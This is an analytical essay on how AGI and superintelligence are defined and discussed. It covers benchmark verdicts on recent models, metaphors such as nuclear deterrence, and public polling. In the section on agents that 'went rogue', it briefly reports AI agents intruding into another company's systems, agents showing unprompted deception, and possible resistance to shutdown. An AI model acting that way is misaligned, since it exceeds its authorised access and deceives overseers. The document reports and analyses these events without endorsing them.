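Mark Zuckerberg introduced "personal superintelligence" in a 2025 letter about Meta's plans. He described AI that knows its users well and helps them pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work under central control. The phrase is about who directs the AI and who benefits. Because it doesn't specify how capable the AI must be, Meta could apply it to a good assistant on a pair of glasses. It also draws attention away from unemployment.

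Suleyman's term, also from 2025, is "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and always serves people. He expected much of it to be specialised, with medicine as a leading example. Bostrom would call a system of that kind a medical superintelligence and keep the unqualified word for something broader. A Microsoft system that escaped human control would no longer be humanist, so the company can pursue superintelligence while defining the frightening version as something else. The name also makes it easy to overlook the separate question of whether engineers can build the version he describes.

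None of this makes the definitions wrong. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a criterion isn't false just because its author profits from it, but that the author's interest makes it less suitable as a public standard, much like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates.

### One model, four verdicts

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good test case because it is among the strongest commercial models and several outsiders have tried it on real work.

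Some of what Claude Fable 5.2 does is far beyond any individual. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out in such detail that a computer can check every step. No person could type such a proof in that time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a business school professor, asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, annotated them from Auden's published criticism and checked its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the job would have taken people months.

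The weaknesses are harder to list, because they are no longer mainly simple mistakes. The first version of the Auden site was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but noticed none of them itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 can also be very slow. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks it first of 74 models for intelligence, but at the Max setting it took nearly four minutes to begin an answer and 44 minutes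 to finish an average task. It accepts text and images but produces only text.

| Definition | Verdict on Fable 5.2 | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | arguably AGI, at the "Competent" level | how many failures "most tasks" allows |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | not AGI; 88 points at best | hearing, speech and probably memory |
| OpenAI's charter | not AGI | autonomy and physical work |
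| Schmidt's "sum of humans" | not superintelligence | whether people can still do things it can't |

The Levels verdict is the hardest to decide. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and he judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The "Competent" level requires only the ability of a median skilled adult, so a system that nearly meets Mollick's standard may well pass. Epoch's results count against it, though they come from a small number of tasks at one unusual employer. The Auden site also counts against it, because the model couldn't tell that its lessons were dull. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills and similar self-directed abilities among the tasks a general system must handle, and the model still falls short there.

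We can tell without testing that the model would not qualify under the battery. Hearing and speech are worth ten points and remembering sounds is worth another two, so a model that neither takes in nor produces sound can score at most 88. If it also scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, it could score at most 78. This seems a strange reason to deny general intelligence to a machine that solves open problems in physics. A deaf mathematician would lose many of the same points, and nobody would question hers. Anthropic could also recover some of the points by connecting the model to a separate speech program, without making it any cleverer. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but admit that this is like saying people become more intelligent when given a calculator.

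The word "autonomous" is the main obstacle to saying that current models meet OpenAI's definition. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and waterworks were coming up for tender. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before launch, and he guessed that a person would have to put in a few hours a week to make the business work. In an earlier post, *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote that the previous generation of models could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". That is high praise for a tool, but a system that needs such guidance isn't autonomous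 in the charter's sense. The charter also makes no exception for physical jobs, so anyone who wanted to say that the models meet its definition would have to narrow "work" to work at a computer, as Mollick does.

Fable 5.2 most clearly falls short of Schmidt's standard, which compares it with the sum of humans. That sum includes Epoch's employees, so if they are better than the model at planning a research project, humanity combined is too. But the model also solved the two black-hole problems, which all of humanity had failed to solve. It has therefore surpassed humanity combined on a few tasks, while on others it does worse than a single competent office worker.

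Companies do not apply their own definitions carefully. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said AGI was here. A month later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65 per cent of the requirements on Epoch's tasks, on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who work for Epoch, wrote that AI could "not yet" do their colleagues' jobs. Brockman may have had another definition in mind, but on this evidence the definition in OpenAI's charter was not met.

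### Why uneven capability blurs the line

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because nobody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. Even a change in phrasing or formatting can make it fail a task it would otherwise get right.

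Stronger models still show the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, as 98 per cent. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent, at about 40 minutes a task. The leading models also differ from one another, so which is "closer to AGI" depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), its successor came first on a set of 206 professional tasks but did badly on the software ones.

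People's abilities are uneven too, but less so. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so a single score describes a person fairly well, and we get used to inferring one ability from another. An editor who met a person who knew Auden as well as Fable does would expect that person to have some sense of what bores students. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions are "dramatically off the mark" for AI because current models lack some of the abilities that produce human performance, including the ability to monitor one's own work. These models fail at different tasks from us, and in different ways.

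Someone has to choose a rule for turning an uneven set of scores into a single verdict, and reasonable rules give different verdicts. GPT-5 averaged 57 per cent on the Hendrycks battery, with zero on its weakest ability and more than 50 per cent on five of the ten. If the passing mark were 50 per cent, GPT-5 would pass on its average but fail on its lowest score. It would also fail, by one ability, if it had to pass a majority of them.

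*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with the geometric mean. For *n* scores this is the *n*th root of their product, (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*), so one very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-4 had scored 100 per cent on four parts of general knowledge and zero on the fifth, current and popular culture. The ordinary average of these scores is 80, and the paper's figure is 6.3. That figure is partly an artefact, because the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and the paper replaced the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given about 40. GPT-4's general knowledge can therefore score 80, 40, 6 or 0, depending on the type of average and the treatment of the zero, without any disagreement about which questions it answered correctly.

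Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead, since a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of ten scores. The profile is less misleading, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to the question "is this AGI?"

Requiring a pass on every ability avoids the problem of averages and reveals every gap in a machine, but by the same standard most people would lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, who also work from ten abilities, hold that a system that lags behind people on any one of them can't match the generality of human intelligence. They describe a system that beats the median person on all ten as matching at least half of their human sample, but the share of people who beat the median on all ten must be well under half. It would be one in 1,024 if the abilities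 were unrelated, and it is higher because they are related. A full score on the Hendrycks battery has the same problem because it requires mastery of every part. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this goes beyond what a college degree implies.

### Will better measurement settle it?

One response is that testing will never end the argument. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still dispute whether it is a democracy, because one cares more about the elections and the other about the courts. Neither will give up the word, since calling a country a democracy also praises it. Gallie thought such disputes could go on for ever among people who were neither confused nor dishonest.

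Aguilera Briones argues that AGI works in much the same way. It has many components, people can weigh them differently, and saying that a machine has it credits somebody with a great achievement. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, critics mostly accepted their account of what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. Of the five families of definition he considers, only the one based on performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the економic family could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself on material from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are dated and open to challenge. However, the definitions also give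 conflicting verdicts on Fable 5.2, which suggests that the pattern extends beyond the models he considered.

He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that people who dispute a term's meaning share an example they all accept. The human mind seems a fair candidate for that example. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about which human features a machine needs.

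Burnell and colleagues think the field lacks good measurements. They would test systems on private tasks that no model has seen, have an independent party check the results, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They point out that researchers have few good tests of learning, attention, social understanding or the ability to monitor one's own thinking. This is a strong point, because people arguing over Fable 5.2 often lack that information. Mollick, for example, could not decide whether the dull Auden site showed a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted, and a good test might have shown which it was.

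Test results have already made one reason for saying no out of date. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test it. The best competition result Aguilera Briones could cite in 2025 was 24 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a later version, ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who based their doubts on those puzzles should now change their mind or explain what the puzzles missed. Choosing to explain would be some evidence for Gallie's side, although scientists also normally do this when a test turns out to be too easy.

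Forecasts roughly show how much of the disagreement is about words. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cite a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two milestones sound almost alike. Rewording a single milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, often reach very different conclusions. Those people disagree about the future of the technology.

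Both views therefore seem partly right. Better tests would settle many disputes about what a given system can do, but not how much hearing matters compared with physics, or whether brilliance in one area makes up for failure in another. People can agree on a convention without resolving such questions of value, as economists did with "unemployment", which is also a loaded word. The American government publishes six versions of the unemployment rate and treats one as official. No body has comparable authority over "AGI", and the companies with the most at stake have good reasons to keep the definition open.

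The meaning of "superintelligence" looks more settled only because today's systems are still some distance from it. None of the definitions from Good to Schmidt clearly covers Fable 5.2, so experts who define the word quite differently can still agree on whether the model is superintelligent. They will find it harder to agree about a later model that outperforms every scientist but still needs someone to tell it that its lessons are dull.

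## How do comparisons and metaphors shape the debate?

People who cannot agree on a definition of superintelligence often explain it by comparing it to electricity, a nuclear weapon, a new species or a country of geniuses. Each comparison also implies a view of what the danger is, what causes it and what the remedy should be, and listeners who accept the comparison tend to accept that view too.

The call for "an FDA for AI", one of several such proposals listed in a Rockefeller Foundation essay, is an example. The FDA approves medicines in the United States. It requires trials before sale (the remedy) because companies may want to sell products they have not tested properly (the cause), which could harm patients (the danger). Anyone who proposes an FDA for AI assumes that all three apply to AI, but each assumption could be right or wrong separately. The cause applies well, since AI companies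 also have reasons to sell too early. The remedy fits less well, because AI systems can cause problems before they are sold. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) entered another company's computers while OpenAI was still testing the agents. An agency that examined finished products before sale would have acted too late to prevent this.

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Matthijs Maas, 2023) collects 55 comparisons for AI. Some concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick) or how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"). Others concern how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave), how they use it (as a judge, a weapon) or its side effects (a pollutant). The list includes "frontier model", which most people now read as a technical term. Maas points out that a frontier suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a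 wild place with little organised oversight.

Maas finds that metaphors have influenced technology at every stage from research to the courtroom. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with". The American government spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think". The US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and this helped lead to the creation of a Cyber Command. In court, artists suing the makers of image generators have called the software a "collage tool" that stores compressed copies of their work. Its defenders reply that it is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that would make a finding of infringement much less likely.

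Maas doesn't want people to give up analogies, and suggests that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a comparison as a whole, but the conclusions people draw from it can be wrong. For example, "AI is like a nuclear weapon" is hard to refute, but people may conclude from it that rivals will be able to see how close we are, as they could with nuclear weapons, and that is a factual claim that may be false.

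### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison appeals especially to people who work on national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states need a strategy for superintelligence just as they once needed one for nuclear weapons. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Eric Schmidt was discussing when he complained of missing language. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every government would expect this, which should deter them all from trying.

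The comparison is sound in two respects. A technology can upset the balance of power, and a great power is unlikely to stay calm while a rival gains a decisive lead. *Refining MAIM*, by the research organisation MIRI, credits *Superintelligence Strategy* with raising this problem, although MIRI doubts the scheme would work.

But MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it echoes. Nuclear rivals already have their weapons and threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using MAIM threatens to sabotage an AI project its rival has not finished. Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor is a closer nuclear precedent. The threat therefore depends on knowing when a rival is close to finishing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe this reliably. Wildeford's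 *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that AI has no clear red lines, that victims may not know who sabotaged them, and that they may be unable to retaliate.

The lack of a clear red line for superintelligence is partly a problem of vocabulary. Instruments on other continents can detect a large nuclear test, and nobody disputes what happened. But people who can use Claude Fable 5.2 every day still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. If a government threatened to attack any project "close to superintelligence", peace would depend on a phrase that its rival might sincerely understand differently.

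*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threatening data centres with missiles, at the risk of nuclear escalation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a reasonable prediction about how frightened governments behave, but a weaker reason to expect the stability that people associate with the Cold War.

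The comparison between AI and nuclear technology can also support a very different policy. Some people who make it share Schmidt's view of the danger but want an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency instead of sabotage.

### A new species

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* illustrates the astonishment that ChatGPT caused by quoting Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and pioneer of neural networks, who wrote in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and began to talk to us. Bostrom's chimpanzees and Conitzer's ants are similar comparisons, as is the suggestion in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* that humans have not dealt with another humanlike life form since the Neanderthals died out.

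Such comparisons prepare people for unfamiliar combinations of strengths and weaknesses. Mollick said in 2024 that working with AI is easiest "if you think of it like an alien person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant this metaphorically, but someone who expects an alien will be less surprised when a very capable model misses something obvious.

The comparison is less reliable about motives and origins. Animals compete for food and avoid death because their ancestors survived by doing so, and AI systems have no such ancestry. An AI system might still resist being switched off, for example because it could not otherwise finish its task, but that claim needs a separate argument. Aliens also arrive from elsewhere, whereas AI comes from identifiable companies that choose how to train it. In *AIs are genies*, Berens complains that many fears about AI are alien-invasion stories and prefers to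 compare AI to genies. The genie comparison restores a human role, since a person makes the wish.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao objects to people attributing "super" versions of their own traits to machines without a clear theory of what those traits are. "Superintelligence" is an obvious example. Bostrom's definition partly avoids the objection because it concerns how well a system performs and does not require a humanlike mind. But many people will hear the word without the definition.

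Comparing AI to a species can support opposing policies. People usually try to keep out an invasive species, which suggests containment or a ban. But they have obligations to a new kind of person, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* favours liberation and legal rights for humanlike machine minds. Choosing between these policies would require knowing whether the systems are conscious, and calling them a species doesn't help answer that, since bacteria belong to species too.

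### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei summarized "powerful AI" as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase combines Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence in a way people can picture. Everyone has some idea of what millions of talented people could do for science, business or war, so the phrase corrects the common assumption that very advanced AI would be a single clever chatbot.

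The geniuses in a real country disagree with one another, however, and some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. If a million teachers were copies of one who cannot tell when a lesson is boring, the problem would affect schools across the country. The word "genius" also suggests good judgement in every area, which we have little reason to expect from models with uneven abilities. Amodei does think models resemble people in more than ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he writes that they inherit a vast range of "humanlike motivations" from the first stage of their training. If so, we may learn something from the comparison about how the geniuses would behave, but researchers would have to establish this by studying models.

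The word "country" in Amodei's phrase makes superintelligence sound like a matter of national security, because governments deal with foreign countries through diplomats, spies and armies. It also makes it seem urgent that the country be friendly. If Amodei had written "a workforce of geniuses", more people would have thought about their jobs. "Country" also implies sovereignty, which a data centre doesn't have. The words "in a datacenter" are probably the easiest part of the phrase to forget, but they are the most useful to a regulator, because a data centre belongs to a company and stands on some government's territory, where officials can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity.

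### An ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject talk of AI as a species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. They forecast how AI will develop, but the comparison can be useful even to people who doubt that forecast.

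The main advantage of comparing AI to electricity is that it draws attention to the people responsible. Power companies, electricians and safety inspectors manage electricity and keep it safe, and nobody investigating a fire concludes that the current acted on its own. The comparison also helps lawmakers remember that a technology's effects depend on how people install and use it.

Nothing in the history of electricity corresponds to recursive self-improvement, in which a machine designs a better version of itself, or to a machine that looks for another route when someone blocks the one it was using. People who fear superintelligence are worried about exactly these differences, so a comparison with electricity that leaves them out cannot show that the fear is mistaken.

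Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping control of AI does not require drastic policy interventions. They favour resilience, the ability of institutions to adapt to harms nobody predicted. Some readers took "normal" to mean that those harms would be predictable or small. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that the word may have caused the misunderstanding and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Comparing AI to electricity does not imply light regulation either, since most countries have strict wiring codes and many places do not allow an unlicensed person to install a fuse box.

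### Human-like words and the law

A single word can imply a comparison. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that human-like terms misdirect public concern and derail regulation. The problem began when John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from cybernetics, then the leading approach. The name has since led people to discuss computers by comparing them with human minds.

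Sinha's main example comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". A person who hallucinates has temporarily stopped perceiving the world correctly, but in Sinha's account, a language model is predicting plausible text whether its answer is true or false. The choice of word could affect the law. A regulator who sees false answers as occasional lapses might ask the company to fix them, but if they are part of normal operation, it makes more sense to require someone to check the answers wherever mistakes could do serious harm, such as in court filings.

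This is a good reason to avoid "hallucination", but Sinha goes too far in concluding that a model has no concept of truth. A bathroom scale also works the same way whether its reading is right or wrong, but it still measures weight. A regulator mainly needs to know how often a system is wrong and whether users can tell.

In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, Mishra (2026) argues that people usually explain something obscure by comparing it to something they understand, but saying that a machine "thinks" compares it to the human mind, which is also poorly understood. People feel that they know how a mind works because they have one. STOA (2021), a European Parliament body that studies new technology, adds that describing machines as doing things "like humans" encourages people to build AI that competes with workers instead of complementing them.

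### When models "go rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* quotes headlines from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* that said OpenAI's models "went rogue", and one from *Wired* that said they "escaped containment". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". A month later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account in which "civilizations" of agents formed a conspiracy and some agents sacrificed themselves.

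In a reply to Patel that appears in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that such language distracts attention from OpenAI's lax precautions, makes the agents' behaviour harder to understand and encourages calls for AI rights. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) stressed that OpenAI had by its own admission seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. *Going rogue* (Ahmed, 2026) called the language convenient for AI companies, since humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act on their own.

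In September the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) reports that the AP advised them to explain instead what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

Defenders of these words reply that some of them are the most accurate short description available. Patel saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when behaviour is hard to understand without it. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people often use mental words without meaning them literally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). He also warned of the opposite mistake, arguing that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable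 than they are (Hurley, 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*).

This reply is persuasive for words about goals. Seth compared the agents to water, which "finds its way down a slope", but water never climbs a hill to get further down the other side. An agent may spend hours on steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. Engineers who know that an agent is pursuing a goal can predict that it will look for a second route when they close the first. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know what moves Deep Blue will make can still predict that it will win. Even critics of the word "rogue" use words about goals. Oli Buckley, a computer security professor quoted in Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, denied that the models had developed an agenda of their own, but said they had "pursued that objective" too far.

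Words about feelings lack this advantage. Saying that an agent was frustrated or gave its life for its comrades adds little to a prediction of what it will do next, and it invites readers to pity or fear something that may have no experiences. The stylebook treats "want" and "feel" alike, although "want" can describe a goal as well as a feeling. Yet its 2026 edition has an entry for "AI agent", which *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) summarises as a system designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf. It would be hard to explain what such a system does without mentioning a goal.

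| Wording | What is accurate | What it wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "went rogue" | the company did not intend the intrusion | the agents had once been loyal, and the fault was theirs alone |
| "escaped", "breakout" | the agents crossed a boundary the company meant to keep | they longed for freedom, or nobody could stop them |
| "civilization" | many agents worked together | they had a society and a culture |
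| "died", "sacrificed" | some agents stopped running | they had been alive and knew what death was |
| "malfunction" | the result was unwelcome | a part had broken |
| "pursued its objective" | the agents kept working towards a goal | possibly that they chose the goal themselves |

The plainest mechanical word in the table, "malfunction", is also misleading. Buckley describes agents that received an objective and worked in a setting that rewarded successful intrusion, so engineers looking for a broken part would miss the problem. Seth's own alternative, that agents do what their code tells them to do, is similarly misleading because programmers do not write out a trained model's behaviour line by line. Ahmed quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that another company's agents had shown deception "without specific prompting".

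It is harder to say whether "rogue" lets companies avoid blame. The headlines in the *Times*, the *Post* and *Wired* all named OpenAI, so readers could easily tell whose models they were, but none mentioned a decision by anyone who worked there. "Rogue trader" similarly draws attention to one employee and away from the managers who set the limits, yet regulators have fined banks over rogue traders. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends attributing agency to people and never to systems. Applied strictly, this would give "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face", which sounds as if the company's staff had planned it. Matthew Kenney, one of the critics in Hurley's account, wrote that OpenAI "built a system that hacked" Hugging Face, which is better because it names the company and still describes what its agents did.

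The evidence about how such words affect readers is weak. A study of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, reported by News From The States, found that journalists attach mental verbs to AI less often than critics suppose. But a few dramatic headlines could affect readers more than thousands of routine articles. *From tools to thieves* (2025) examines which metaphors the public chooses for AI, not how those metaphors affect people's judgement.

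Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". A majority of both groups preferred law-and-order policies, but the majority was smaller among those who read about a virus, who put more weight on measures resembling public health. The effect might be larger for superintelligence, because people have less experience to check the metaphor against, but a result about crime cannot establish that.

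Olson and Ahmed's claim that language like "went rogue" protects companies is plausible, but it rests on examples. They cite no direct test. Such a test would give two groups the same report of an AI incident, with "went rogue" in one version and Kenney's wording in the other, then ask who was responsible and what the government should do.

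## What does the public understand by superintelligence?

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence often say that the public agrees with them, and they have polls to support this. But no published survey appears to have asked a representative sample to define "superintelligence" or "AGI", or even whether they had heard of either term. The available clues come from questions about related terms and from odd patterns in people's answers.

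### What people know

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots. Another 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Nearly everyone had heard of AI, and 48 per cent had heard a lot about it, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

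Most people therefore have something definite in mind when they hear "AI", often a product they can open on a phone. If they work out the meaning of "superintelligence" from its parts, they may picture a chatbot that gives better answers. That picture would leave out self-improvement, large teams of agents and the possible loss of human control. Nobody seems to have checked whether people picture it this way. In spring 2026, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions about AI aloud, and a similar survey could ask about superintelligence.

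Technical terms have spread more slowly than the products. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34 per cent of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the technology behind chatbots, while 48 per cent were not sure. Even among daily AI users, only 41 per cent knew. The survey that comes closest to measuring awareness of superintelligence, an undated one by the polling company Public First, found that 44 per cent of Americans had not known that leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, and that 23 per cent thought trying was a good idea. Some respondents must have formed their opinion during the survey, having just learned of the project.

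People's forecasts also suggest that they do not use the terms as experts do. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked American adults when various kinds of AI would arrive. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports a median answer of two years for AI with "general intelligence" and five years for human-level AI, although many experts treat those as the same thing. The median was also five years for both superintelligence and sentient AI. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once, as Good did, but whether a machine has feelings is a separate question from how capable it is. Many respondents may have given a similar answer for anything that sounded very advanced.

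### What people say they want

Americans are wary of AI in general. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent held that view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

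One of the most detailed polls on superintelligence itself is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The polling firm asked about "Superhuman AI" rather than "superintelligence", and defined it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition. Respondents also read six examples, including solving old mathematical problems, designing better AI, and planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". The firm told them that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to be fast, perhaps taking weeks, and that the technology might bring enormous benefits or extreme risks.

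After reading this, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

The Future of Life Institute sponsored the poll and released the results alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for prohibition that it organised in October 2025. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that only 5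 per cent wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The other 95 per cent include people who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette counts those people as supporters of development, and puts total support at 16 per cent.

A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Outright opposition was lower in the 2025 poll, at 30 per cent, probably because that poll offered a middle option, "only once it is safe", which many of those opposed in the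 later poll would have chosen.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, used the word "superintelligence" without defining it. It asked whether they agreed that "development of superintelligence should be prohibited" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Forty-five per cent agreed strongly and 24 per cent somewhat, while 9 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent were not sure. In an earlier poll, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, a similar share, 21 per cent, had no view.

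That uncertainty might come from the word "superintelligence". Respondents were surer about another statement in the February poll, which described behaviour and said that companies must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Sixty-two per cent agreed strongly and 18 per cent were not sure. However, 25 per cent were also unsure whether society should share the benefits of AI broadly, a statement with no technical terms. A prohibition is also more drastic than a design rule, so people who understood "superintelligence" might still have hesitated.

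### One policy, several answers

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that conducts polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, so readers can compare three questions about whether companies should have to wait for proof of safety or control.

| What voters had to decide | For waiting | Against |
|---|---|---|
| whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% |
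| whether to ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| whether to have almost exactly the same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could accurately quote 82, 63 or 21 per cent. The first question only asked people to agree or disagree, without mentioning any drawback or alternative, and people tend to agree when asked this way. It also concerned AI "smarter than humans", which many people would place well above today's models, whereas the ban would apply to the next improvement.

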